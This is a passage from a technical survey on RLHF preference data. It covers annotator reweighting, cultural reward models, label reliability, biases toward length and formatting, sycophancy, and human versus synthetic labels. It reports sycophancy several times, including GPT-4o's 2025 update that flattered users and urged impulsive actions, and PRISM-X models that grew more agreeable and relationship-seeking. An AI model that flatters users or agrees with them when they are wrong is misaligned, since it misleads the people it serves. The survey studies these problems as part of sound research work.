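If a dataset records who gave each label, a developer can correct an unbalanced mix by reweighting, which means counting some people's labels more than others'. The usual reward model loss counts every pair equally. Reweighting multiplies each pair's loss by a weight that depends on the annotator's group $g$:

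$$\omega_g = \frac{\text{group's share of users}}{\text{group's share of labels}}$$

In the two-group example, group A gives 70% of the labels but makes up 30% of the users, so its weight is 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. Group B's weight is 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. The weighted share of labels favouring response 1 is 0.7 × 0.43 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 2.33 × 0.2, or 0.41, which equals the share of the application's users who favour it.

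The correction makes the data less precise. If $\omega_i$ is the weight of label $i$, a standard formula from survey statistics estimates how many equally weighted labels would be as informative:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \omega_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \omega_i^2}$$

The 1,000 labels in the example are worth about 570. If group B had given only 20 of them, each of those 20 labels would need a weight of 35, and the dataset would be worth about 41 labels. The estimated share favouring response 1 would be 41%, give or take 12 percentage points, so the developer couldn't tell which response its users prefer. It would be worse if all 20 labels came from one person, because the weights would count that person's tastes as the preferences of 70% of the users.

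Groups become small as soon as a developer combines characteristics. Six age bands, two genders and five ethnic groups make 60 combinations, or an average of five people each in a sample of 300. Kirk and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to make PRISM's UK and US samples match the census more closely, although they selected a subset of participants instead of weighting them. Matching the census exactly would have required 0.83 of a Black woman aged 18 to 24, and there were no Asian women aged 45 to 54 to include. Weighting could not have fixed that gap either, because a group with no labels has nothing to weight. The final samples had 243 people in the UK and 230 in the US, still with too few over-65s in the UK and too many white people in the US.

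Reweighting also assumes that the people in the dataset answer as others in their group would. A 70-year-old who does paid surveys online may want different answers from one who rings the pharmacy because the website is confusing, and weighting by age doesn't correct for that difference.

How a project recruited its annotators can create a similar problem. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained small reward models on labels from random subsets of annotators in a balanced, English-only part of Community Alignment. The models were much less accurate on unseen pairs from annotators with no more than a secondary education. These annotators' English and choice of topics were similar to everyone else's, but nearly all of them had joined in the second round of recruitment. The effects of education and recruitment round therefore can't be separated in this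 data, and a developer that gave these annotators' labels more weight might be correcting for education or amplifying some quirk of that round.

### Reward models for particular countries

Another approach is to train a separate reward model for each group. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) does this for seven countries in PRISM: Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. Its models start from two public reward models, a small one from Open Assistant and the 8-billion-parameter one from Tulu 3.

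Their method also weights pairs, but by how much a general reward model disagrees with the label. The full version first drops most of the pairs on which the general model agrees with the country's annotators, since these add little information about that country. It then gives less weight to pairs on which the model and the annotators strongly disagree. With the default setting, a pair gets a weight of 0.37 if the general model scores the rejected response one point higher than the chosen one, and 0.05 if the gap is three points.

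The table shows average accuracy on pairs from people the reward models hadn't seen:

| Training | Open Assistant | Tulu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No country data | 58.6% | 62.6% |
| All of the country's pairs, equally weighted | 62.1% | 62.9% |
| Weighting only | 61.1% | 63.0% |
| Dropping and weighting, tuned settings | 63.4% | 61.8% |

Country data improved the weaker reward model by up to five points, but the stronger one by less than half a point. This doesn't prove national preferences are unimportant, because there was very little data to learn from. PRISM has about 50 to 90 people from each of these countries, and Oh and colleagues kept only 15% of them for testing, so each country's score depends on about ten people.

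The weighting rule also involves a judgement about whose preferences count. It treats strong disagreement with the general model as a likely mistake or an extreme view, but such disagreement could equally be the clearest sign of a real difference between countries. If a pharmacy chain applied the rule to its own labels, it would give the least weight to the pairs where its standard differs most from a general chatbot's.

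Country may not be the best way to divide people. Zhang and colleagues found far more disagreement within countries than between them. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that a national average can hide minority views. Their data is also entirely in English, so the reward models for Chile and Mexico learned from people who could chat comfortably in a second language.

### Is tailored data more representative?

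A developer that collects its own data can choose its annotators, but a vendor's workforce may resemble the application's users less than the participants in a broad public dataset do. Suppose 45% of the pharmacy chain's customers are over 55. A team of 40 contractors with the same age distribution as the InstructGPT respondents would include about two people over 55, and their labels would need a weight of about nine to match the customers' ages. PRISM has about 300 participants over 55, whose labels would need a weight of only 2.2. After this weighting, PRISM's effective sample size would be about 72% of its original size.

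Few of PRISM's conversations are about medicines, but the chain could use it to check whether older and younger people prefer different kinds of answer, for instance in length or directness. If they do, it is worth controlling for age when the chain collects its own labels. If they don't, the chain can worry less about its annotators' ages, at least for style.

The chain also has to decide whom the data should represent. Labels from its pharmacists would record a professional standard, which may be the right one for questions about doses even though pharmacists are not a representative sample of customers. For questions of tone and clarity, the chain would want its customers' views, although even a customer's sincere preference may not show what serves them best. Some public datasets allow a similar choice. MultiPref, for example, has labels from both experts and crowdworkers.

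Setting quotas before collection works better than reweighting afterwards. If the chain wants 2,000 comparisons from customers, it can reserve 900 for people over 55 and limit each person to 20, so that at least 45 older customers take part. Recruiting only through its website would miss customers who prefer to phone or come in, so it should also recruit at the counter.

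## Do recorded choices reveal the preferences that matter?

A developer can recruit the right people and still fail to record the preferences that matter. A label shows which response someone picked after a minute or two of reading, which may not be the one they would pick after thinking it over, checking the facts or following the advice. Suppose one of the pharmacy chain's customers takes blood pressure tablets, has a sore back and hopes to hear that ibuprofen is fine. One response says it is, warmly and at length. The other suggests paracetamol and explains why. The customer picks the first. A short talk with a pharmacist or a high blood pressure reading a week later might change that choice, but the dataset contains only the original one.

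### Is there a preference to record?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some labels may record no preference at all. RLHF assumes that annotators have a preference about each response, that the task captures it, and that combining many labels recovers the truth when annotators disagree. Other researchers had already challenged the third assumption, and Ghafouri and colleagues challenge the first two.

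Ghafouri and colleagues draw on 60 years of research on surveys and judgment. In a 1964 study, people who answered the same political question months apart often gave unrelated answers, which suggests that many had no opinion and answered to be cooperative. People also build preferences on the spot from whatever catches their attention, so they choose differently when a treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" rather than a "10% mortality rate". Annotators who read "helpful" as informative are answering a different question from those who read it as emotionally supportive. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that these problems are worst for unfamiliar questions about values, which annotators increasingly have to judge in alignment work. They accept that people usually have a real preference when one response is clearly better.

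Ghafouri and colleagues checked how consistently people rated similar items in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. When the same person rated two very similar items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt, the response and the model were identical. One participant scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases gave no basis for a preference. In another 14, two reasonable standards conflicted, as when someone gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

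This evidence is weaker than the examples suggest. The 44 cases all come from ratings that already differed by 15 points, so they can't show how common each problem is. PRISM participants saw up to four responses together, and the same greeting may get a lower score beside a livelier one. The PluriHarms comparison uses only seven pairs of prompts.

More importantly, inconsistent answers may not cancel out. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The rating scale could explain part of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings. Someone who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so removing inconsistent annotators may favour the strictest ones.

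The best reply to concerns about unstable answers is that existing methods can already handle them. If someone picks response A three times in four, the Bradley-Terry model represents that as a small difference in scores. This works for guesses, which act like labels flipped at random, but it fails when wording or order sways many people the same way. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that guesses and choices that depend on wording need different treatment, because a developer can discard a guess but has to rewrite a question whose wording changes the answer. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether removing inconsistent answers improves a reward model.

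Few public datasets show the same pair to the same person twice, but a developer collecting its own data can do so cheaply. The pharmacy chain could repeat 50 pairs for each pharmacist a few weeks later, with the responses in the opposite order. Suppose pharmacists always repeat a choice when they have a real preference and otherwise guess. If they have one on a share $s$ of the pairs, they will repeat their choice in a share

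$$R = s + \frac{1-s}{2}$$

of cases. A repeat rate of 80% would mean they had a real preference on only 60% of the pairs.

### What people ask for and what they reward

People can have real priorities and still reward something else when they rate responses. PRISM's participants used sliders to say how important various qualities were to them before they rated any responses. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares these stated priorities with their later ratings, using data from 1,396 participants and 29,347 responses. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants gave helpfulness an average importance of 90, factual and informative content 89, creativity 70, and reflecting their own values 54.

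To find out what the ratings rewarded, Chen and colleagues measured 12 features in the text of each response. Seven approximated qualities from the survey, and five were features the survey hadn't mentioned. They then compared responses to the same prompt, allowing for differences between the models that wrote them. The table shows how a typical increase (one standard deviation) in some of these features changed the rating, with the others held constant:

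| Feature | Change in rating (scale of 1 to 100) |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.6 |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.7 |
| Lists and headings | +1.9 |
| Coherence | +1.6 |
| Words of caution | +0.1 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | −2.1 |

Length was most strongly associated with scores, even though the survey had no question about it and PRISM had instructed the models to keep their responses under 50 words. On these figures, a response that was one standard deviation longer and one standard deviation less relevant would score about two points higher. These are correlations, however, and longer responses may score higher because they contain more useful information.

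How closely people's choices matched what they said they valued depended on how Chen and colleagues measured the qualities in question. When they used text features, ranking a quality one standard deviation higher among one's priorities added only 0.09 points to the weight of the matching feature, which could be chance. But some of these features were crude. The one for factual content counted numbers and capitalised words. When Chen and colleagues instead used other participants' opinions of how factual, creative or safe each model was, the figure rose to 0.93 points. People who valued creativity tended to prefer models that others found creative, but their sliders revealed little about which features of the text made a response seem creative.

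Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less weight to length in later ones, a difference their slider settings didn't predict. A developer will therefore probably learn more from a specific question, such as "Would you rather have two sentences or two paragraphs?", than from asking how much people value conciseness. Still, nothing participants said about themselves improved predictions of their choices much. A model of everyone's ratings ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly. Adding the most useful personal information raised that by 0.13 percentage points, while using a better model of everyone's ratings raised it by 1.11.

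### Layout, confidence and refusals

Voters on Chatbot Arena show similar habits. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) compared their votes with a language model's judgments of which response in each pair showed more of a given trait. The score, which runs from −1 to 1, multiplies the agreement beyond chance by the share of pairs in which the trait differs. Across 10,000 conversations from 2024, structured formatting scored 0.17, length 0.16, factual correctness 0.11, confidence 0.10 and admitting uncertainty −0.05.

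For these results, the researchers tested a list of traits they had drawn up beforehand, though their software can also search for new ones. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, use no such list and find all the traits automatically. They turn the two responses in each pair into embeddings and subtract one from the other. A small network called a sparse autoencoder then breaks the difference into 32 possible features, of which about four apply to any one pair. A language model names each feature, and a regression estimates how much it changes a response's chance of winning when length is held constant. The researchers applied this to seven datasets, leaving out questions with a single correct answer:

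| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| SHP | Uses slang or informal language | +7 |
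| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

Some of these preferences conflict. HH-RLHF annotators favoured refusing unethical requests, but Arena voters often chose an unsafe answer over a correct refusal. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to be chosen on Reddit and Arena, but less likely in HH-RLHF. Reddit voters liked a critical stance, while Community Alignment annotators disliked it. A developer that merges such datasets can't easily predict which preference its model will learn.

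Community Alignment's annotators tended to reject responses that mentioned sustainability. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that the topic wasn't relevant to the questions. Hostility to it is an unlikely explanation, because three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Their choices were reasonable, but a reward model trained on them could learn to penalize discussion of sustainability even when a user asks about it.

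A developer that finds such a feature can use it to correct the labels. Movva and colleagues reversed the 1,000 Arena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a reward model on the corrected data. Accuracy on RewardBench 2's safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing gives 25%, and other scores barely changed. Reversing labels had done harm in Yeh and Li's experiments, probably because their methods also reversed many correct labels. Movva and colleagues reversed only one kind of pair and could state their reason for doing so.

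Reward models can also learn shortcuts that nobody would list as a preference. Verhoeven and colleagues found that the best predictor of a reward model's success on a PRISM pair was which language models had written the two responses. The reward models were not given the language models' names, so they had evidently learned to recognise and reward the style of popular models.

### Agreement with the user

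Sycophancy means agreeing with users or flattering them when they need correcting. A common explanation is that annotators like agreement and models learn to agree from their labels. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, allowing for the fact that users are often right.

They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets and kept the 41,783 in which the user had made a claim. A language model judged whether each claim was valid and placed each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit agreement. In a separate check, its verdicts on whether agreement was inappropriate matched the human majority on 92% of 299 items. The table shows how often the preferred response was the more agreeable one:

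| Dataset | More agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap (points) | Equally agreeable | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 39.6% | 18,060 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 51.8% | 12,759 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 69.8% | 10,964 (32,891 pairs) |

Without the ties, the more agreeable response won 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. Dividing the examples by the kind of claim shows larger differences:

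| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often appropriate, which undercuts the case that human feedback teaches models to flatter. Their figures support this conclusion better for HH-RLHF than for Chatbot Arena, where the largest gap they report is for invalid claims about morals or relationships. However, that group may contain as few as 100 pairs, so its margin of error would be about 15 points. The gap in Arena also rose from 7.8 points when stakes were low to 16.3 when they were high, while in HH-RLHF it fell from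 12.5 to 2.9.

Community Alignment's annotators may have liked agreement less because Meta told them to follow their own opinions. But a single model also wrote all the responses in that dataset, with instructions to express different values, so the study can't show whether the annotators, their instructions or the responses made the difference.

A weak preference in the data can still have a large effect on a trained model. Under the Bradley-Terry model, winning 59% of comparisons corresponds to a score advantage of about 0.36. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the policy that best fits the penalised objective multiplies the odds of the more agreeable response by $e^{0.36/0.1}$, or more than 30. Real training usually stops well short of this, and other qualities also affect the score. Rewarding agreement with valid claims can also do harm if the model learns to agree regardless of whether the user is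 right.

### Feedback from an application's own users

Tailoring can remove some of these biases, because the developer writes the instructions. The pharmacy chain can tell annotators to ignore layout and to mark down any response that accepts a customer's mistake. But words such as "supportive" in the instructions can themselves encourage agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a judge whose written criteria either stressed or played down values such as supportiveness and empathy. Stressing them raised inappropriate agreement by about three percentage points. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect; when values were chosen at random, some raised agreement and others lowered it. The chain can still ask its annotators to value support, provided it also tells them what to do when a customer is wrong.

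Learning from the people who will use a model doesn't prevent the problem either. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 PRISM participants two years after they had rated responses. Each participant talked to four models without knowing which was which. One had been trained on everyone's PRISM ratings, and another had also been adapted to the participant's own. People preferred both to the original Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and to a model that had only a written description of them. But the two trained models were also more sycophantic, wordier and more likely to seek a relationship with the user. Participants rewarded these traits in conversations lasting a few minutes, and those choices don't show how they would feel after months of use.

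OpenAI encountered the problem on a much larger scale in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

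OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company went ahead because of the positive signals from users. It finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions on the 27th to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on the 28th. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

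OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the ratings may not be the only cause. But the trial could hardly have detected a problem with the ratings, because it measured success partly by the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. If the pharmacy chain trains on customers' choices, it needs a test that doesn't depend on those choices, such as having pharmacists read a random sample of conversations.

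### Asking a better question

Hiring experts reduces these biases only modestly. In MultiPref, two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo judged each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. On Findeis and colleagues' scale, the link between length and preference was 0.30 to 0.32 for the experts, 0.37 for the non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. The link between formatting and preference increased in the same order. Some of this may reflect a sound preference for fuller answers. But a developer that switches from expert to AI labels to save money can expect longer and more elaborately formatted responses.

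Another remedy is to ask for a separate rating of each quality, as PKU-SafeRLHF does for helpfulness and harmlessness, so that a developer can decide later how much each should count. The pharmacy chain could always prefer the safer response and use clarity only to break ties. However, an annotator's overall impression can influence every rating. PRISM participants rated chosen responses on seven qualities, and Chen and colleagues found that a model that scored well on one usually scored well on all of them, with an average correlation of 0.92. Longer responses also seemed more factual to participants. Separate ratings therefore work best when each one requires a different check, such as looking up the dose before rating accuracy.

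Developers can also measure qualities such as length and toxicity directly. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) gave reward models four such measurements alongside the text of HH-RLHF. The best model then scored 0.84 at telling chosen from rejected responses (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), whereas no model had reached 0.74 without the measurements. But predicting annotators' choices more accurately doesn't make those choices better. If annotators chose longer responses out of habit, a reward model given the length can copy that habit more closely.

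Written reasons help a developer learn what annotators thought they were rewarding. Movva and colleagues checked 5,000 explanations from Community Alignment against the features their method had found in the same pairs. About 60% matched at least one feature, compared with 33% for features chosen at random. But Chen and colleagues found that participants' ratings of why they had chosen a response closely followed how good it seemed, and hardly its measurable features. An annotator may sincerely write "more informative" about a response that is merely longer. A pharmacy chain can learn from written reasons that a pharmacist has misread the instructions, but to find a bias toward length, it has to count the words in the chosen and rejected responses.

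The chain can also give both responses in a pair the same length and layout, so that neither feature can sway the choice. The reward model would then learn nothing about length from these pairs, so the chain would still need some of the pairs described earlier, in which the longer answer is wrong.

Asking people again once they know how things turned out is the remedy that comes closest to capturing a considered preference. *RLHS* (2025) tested this with two versions of Llama 3 8B that helped people decide whether to buy a product. One was trained on immediate feedback and the other on feedback that took some of the outcome into account. Participants rated the conversation after deciding and again when they knew more about the result. The version trained on immediate feedback scored marginally higher at first, averaging 3.74. In the second round its ratings fell significantly, and the other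 version was clearly ahead with an average of 3.71.

Medical advice is harder to judge by its results, because bad advice often does no visible harm. If unsafe advice causes a noticeable problem for 2% of the people who follow it, the pharmacy chain could call 200 of them a week later and only about four would report one. Many of the others might praise the advice. The chain would learn more by having a pharmacist explain the risk to each customer and then asking which response they would choose now.

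## What does a fixed budget buy, and does mixing sources help?

Asking better questions makes each label more expensive, so a fixed budget buys fewer of them. The opposite strategy is to buy many cheap labels from a language model. Banerjee and colleagues compared human and synthetic data at the same budget, whereas earlier work had usually compared them at the same number of pairs.

They trained three models (Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B) on two tasks, helpful conversation and summarising Reddit posts. They first trained each model to imitate the chosen responses in its dataset, then used DPO on the same pairs. They priced a human-labelled pair at $1.30, the estimate from Anthropic's red-teaming project. A synthetic pair cost 1.02 cents for conversation and 1.94 cents for summarisation.

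| Budget | Human pairs | Synthetic conversation pairs | Synthetic summary pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,200 |
| $400 | 307 | 39,000 | 21,000 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 52,000 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | – | – |

The human conversation data came from HelpSteer3's general pairs and from SHP, and the human summaries came from OpenAI's TL;DR dataset. Another language model, gpt-oss-20b, scored each trained model by comparing its responses on 2,048 test prompts with responses that people had preferred. The conversation prompts came from HH-RLHF, and the posts to summarize came from TL;DR.

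### Early and late gains

Most of the gain from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars, and on summarisation within the first $100. After that, win rates levelled off or fell. Olmo's win rate on conversation dropped from 87.6% to 79.4% at the $1,000 tier, while the share of its responses that stopped in mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. A developer can track the share of cut-off responses without paying for a judge, although a steady figure doesn't prove that more training won't make the model worse.

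Human data helped little at first, but results kept improving as spending rose. With up to $1,000 of HelpSteer3 data, all three models stayed close to where they began. At $13,000, HelpSteer3 beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo. On summarisation, human data never matched the best synthetic results. Llama won 59% of comparisons after training on $13,000 of human data, compared with 72% for its best synthetic result.

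Small amounts of human data even made Qwen worse at summarising:

| Human summary pairs | Cost | Qwen's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
| 76 | $100 | 33% |
| 230 | $300 | 20% |
| 769 | $1,000 | 28% |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 10,000 | $13,000 | 52% |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

Banerjee and colleagues suggest that Qwen could already summarise, and that training on too few examples damaged this skill rather than improving it. The other two models could hardly summarise before training, so they had little skill to lose.

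The training settings explain part of the slow start. The models went through each dataset twice, 16 pairs at a time, so 76 pairs produced about ten updates in each stage of training, while $100 of synthetic conversations produced more than 1,200. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that the smaller human datasets didn't have enough pairs for meaningful training, which is why they added the $13,000 tier. The lower tiers show that a few hundred human labels aren't enough to train a model by themselves, but few developers would have expected them to be.

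### The price of a synthetic label

Almost all the money for synthetic data went on labelling. Writing the conversations cost $15.56 in total. An 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3 played both the assistant and a user with a randomly chosen persona, and wrote two candidates for the last reply. About half of the conversations passed filtering. Labelling those cost $1,052.67, because a larger model, Qwen3 32B, judged every pair 32 times with the order of the responses shuffled, and the majority verdict decided the label. For summaries, writing cost $12.64 and labelling cost $2,111.78.

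On average, 92% of the votes on a conversation pair agreed with the majority, so a single vote would usually have given the same label. Using one vote would have cut the price of a pair to about 0.05 cents and the price of the $400 dataset to less than $20. These prices cover only computing, just as the $1.30 covers only annotators.

### Reddit votes made the models worse

SHP was the clear failure. As the models trained on more of it, they stopped improving or got worse, and in all three families the win rate fell below that of the untrained model. Banerjee and colleagues tried the usual remedies together. They used only four forums with well-structured answers (academia, baking, engineering and philosophy), kept one pair per post, and required the preferred comment to have more than twice the other's score. These filters did not close the gap with HelpSteer3.

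They offer three likely reasons. Reddit votes depend on visibility, jokes and a forum's customs as well as helpfulness. The responses are forum comments, so a model that imitates them stops sounding like an assistant. Models trained on SHP also varied the most in answer length, which suggests that the data gave them no consistent target. The second reason probably matters a great deal, because SHP data did help a model in the earlier experiment with engineering and cooking questions, where the judge compared its answers with other forum answers.

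Banerjee and colleagues also report that HH-RLHF did better than SHP and worse than HelpSteer3, even though the test prompts came from HH-RLHF. This result needs confirming because they contradict it in an appendix, where they say they used HH-RLHF only for testing and as a template.

### What the experiment compared

The researchers used public datasets (HelpSteer3, SHP and TL;DR) instead of collecting new human data, and priced them as if a developer had just commissioned them. A developer who reuses HelpSteer3 pays nothing for its labels and can get the "$13,000" result for only the cost of training. Commissioning 10,000 such pairs, with three judgments of each, would cost about $39,000.

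The study therefore doesn't show what $13,000 of bespoke human labels would achieve. If anything, the synthetic data was the more tailored source for conversation. The model that wrote the conversations was given an example from HH-RLHF to guide format and length, and the researchers discarded conversations whose length didn't fit that dataset. HelpSteer3 had no such connection to the test, so tailoring may explain some of the synthetic data's lead on conversation. It can't explain the result on summarisation, where the human pairs came from the same dataset as the test and still did worse.

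On that task, though, the scoring favoured the synthetic labels. The model that labelled the synthetic summaries and the model that scored the test were given the same opening question, and both were told to consider coverage, accuracy and coherence. OpenAI's annotators had followed different instructions in 2020. The scoring model was also told to mark down padding and stray text. Models trained on TL;DR may have lost some comparisons for this reason, since their summaries averaged 213 tokens, compared with 92 for models trained on synthetic data.

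Two of the authors checked the scoring model on 50 comparisons per task. On conversation, they agreed with each other 80% of the time and with the model 72% and 76% of the time. On summaries, they agreed with each other only 60% of the time and with the model 78% and 66% of the time. With 50 items, each figure has a margin of error of 11 to 14 points. In a test on thousands of comparisons, a newer and larger scoring model agreed with the first on 84% of conversations but only 66% of summaries. The finding that human data never catches up on summarisation therefore depends heavily on the choice of scoring model.

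The synthetic ceiling could also rise. Banerjee and colleagues attribute it to the quality of the data, which all came from one small generator and one judge, and today's best models are far more capable than either. But even a stronger judge has to apply the right standard. The pharmacy chain wants its model to ask for the name on the box before giving advice, and the experiment didn't test how well a judge applies an unusual rule like that.

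### Why the mixture did worse

Splitting a budget evenly between the two sources would hardly be a mixture at all, because $6,500 buys 5,000 human pairs or about 640,000 synthetic ones. If a share $\alpha$ of the money goes on human labels, the numbers of pairs stand in the ratio

$$\frac{n_{\text{human}}}{n_{\text{synthetic}}} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{c_{\text{synthetic}}}{c_{\text{human}}} \approx \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{1}{130}$$

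for conversation, where $c$ is the price of a pair. Banerjee and colleagues therefore spent 95% to 99% of $13,000 on human data. The 95% split buys 9,500 human pairs and about 64,000 synthetic ones, and the 99% split buys 9,900 and about 13,000.

On average, no mixture beat the better of the two single sources, and several did worse than both. Llama's win rate on summaries was between 52% and 56% with every mixture, compared with 59% with human data alone and 72% with synthetic data alone. This is odd because each mixture contained almost all of the $13,000 human dataset, so adding the synthetic pairs must have lowered the win rate.

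Theory predicts the opposite. Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CoAct*, derive a bound on how much model labels should help when a developer adds them to clean ones. Let the gap be how far a trained policy falls short of the best possible one. With $N_c$ clean labels and $N_m$ model labels, each wrong at random with probability $\varepsilon$,

$$\frac{\text{Gap}_{\text{clean only}}}{\text{Gap}_{\text{mixture}}} \;\ge\; \sqrt{1 + \frac{N_m(1-2\varepsilon)^2}{N_c}}$$

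If a quarter of the model labels are wrong, each is worth a quarter of a clean label, so adding 64,000 of them to 9,500 clean labels should shrink the gap by a factor of at least 1.6. At one cent per model label, the equivalent of a clean label would cost four cents. Even if 40% of the model labels were wrong, it would cost only about 25 cents, so there would be no reason to pay $1.30 for a clean label.

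The formula fails for Banerjee and colleagues' mixtures because the sources differed in much more than random mistakes. Each source had different writers for its prompts and responses, and its labellers followed different standards. Each model was also first trained to imitate the chosen responses from both sources, which gave it conflicting examples of style. The models trained on mixtures wrote summaries averaging 37 tokens, far shorter than those from models trained on either source alone, and a summary that short can easily omit something important.

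Mixing sources helped in Xu and colleagues' experiments, which varied only the labeller. Their model answered each maths question eight times, and its most common answer became the chosen response and its least common the rejected one. The researchers kept the model's label when its answers mostly agreed, and had a more reliable judge label 300 of the doubtful pairs in each of four rounds. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Llama 3 8B improved from 23.5% to 36.4% with the judge's labels alone and to 41.2% when its own labels were added. On harder competition problems, its own labels added only 0.2 points. The judge was GPT-5 with access to the correct answers, not a person, and questions about tone have no correct answer for the eight attempts to agree on.

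### Mixtures that developers use

Developers who mix sources usually train a reward model, as Meta did for Llama 2. NVIDIA's 82,000 pairs for *Nemotron-Cascade* consist of 10,000 from HelpSteer2, 36,000 from HelpSteer3 (after dropping ties) and about 36,000 made in-house without new human labels. The in-house pairs include the polished but off-topic answers described earlier, which two versions of DeepSeek-V3 helped to produce. NVIDIA also made pairs by asking strong models to write answers with subtle errors, but those pairs didn't work.

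A language model trained against the resulting reward model gained 18 to 20 points on Arena Hard, though its score for following precise instructions fell by 12 to 21 points until a later stage of training restored it. The mixture is therefore usable, but we can't tell whether it beats HelpSteer3 alone, because NVIDIA's comparisons of reward models varied their size and starting point and kept the data fixed. One of those comparisons suggests that adding data has limits. A reward model whose starting model had already learned from 15 million varied preferences did better early in training, but the ordinary version finished slightly ahead, at 95.2 against 94.1 on RewardBench.

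Two differences help reconcile these cases. A reward model doesn't imitate the responses it is trained on, so it can learn from sources with clashing styles. NVIDIA also used synthetic pairs to teach its reward model not to mistake polish for quality, which the human pairs did poorly, whereas Banerjee and colleagues added more pairs of a general kind.

Other mixtures divide the work similarly. *EnGRICH* (2026) trains a reward model on 60,000 pairs. Of these, 12,000 come from HelpSteer3 and have critiques derived from what people wrote, while the other 48,000 have only a label. *Skywork-Reward-V2* used people's labels mainly to guide the models that labelled everything else.

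### Sending only some pairs to people

If human labels cost a hundred times as much as synthetic ones, a developer should buy them only where a model is likely to be wrong. Miranda (2024), in *Hybrid preferences*, describes a method from Ai2 for finding those pairs:

1. Ai2 built MultiPref, in which every pair has both human and GPT-4 labels.
2. It assembled versions of the dataset that used human labels for different selections of pairs and GPT-4's for the rest, trained a reward model on each version, and recorded its score on RewardBench.
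3. It fitted a quadratic regression that predicts this score from the kinds of pairs that went to people, such as those with long prompts or very similar responses.
4. It used the regression to predict scores for many other ways of dividing the pairs, and trained only on the most promising one.

A version of the dataset with about 37% human labels beat one with only human labels, and Ai2 found similar patterns in HelpSteer2 and two other datasets. Human labels helped most on prompts with moderate safety concerns or moderately complex requests. Miranda suggests that simple prompts don't need a person and that very complex ones are as hard for people as for the model. If the same share worked for the pharmacy chain's 10,000 comparisons, its experts would spend 617 hours on them instead of 1,667, and the synthetic labels would cost about $63.

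The chain couldn't copy the division, because the regression was fitted to predict RewardBench scores, and those scores poorly predicted how much people liked the trained model in the experiment with Chatbot Arena voters. The chain would have to fit the regression to its own test pairs instead. The first step also requires both kinds of label for every pair, so the chain would save money only on later data.

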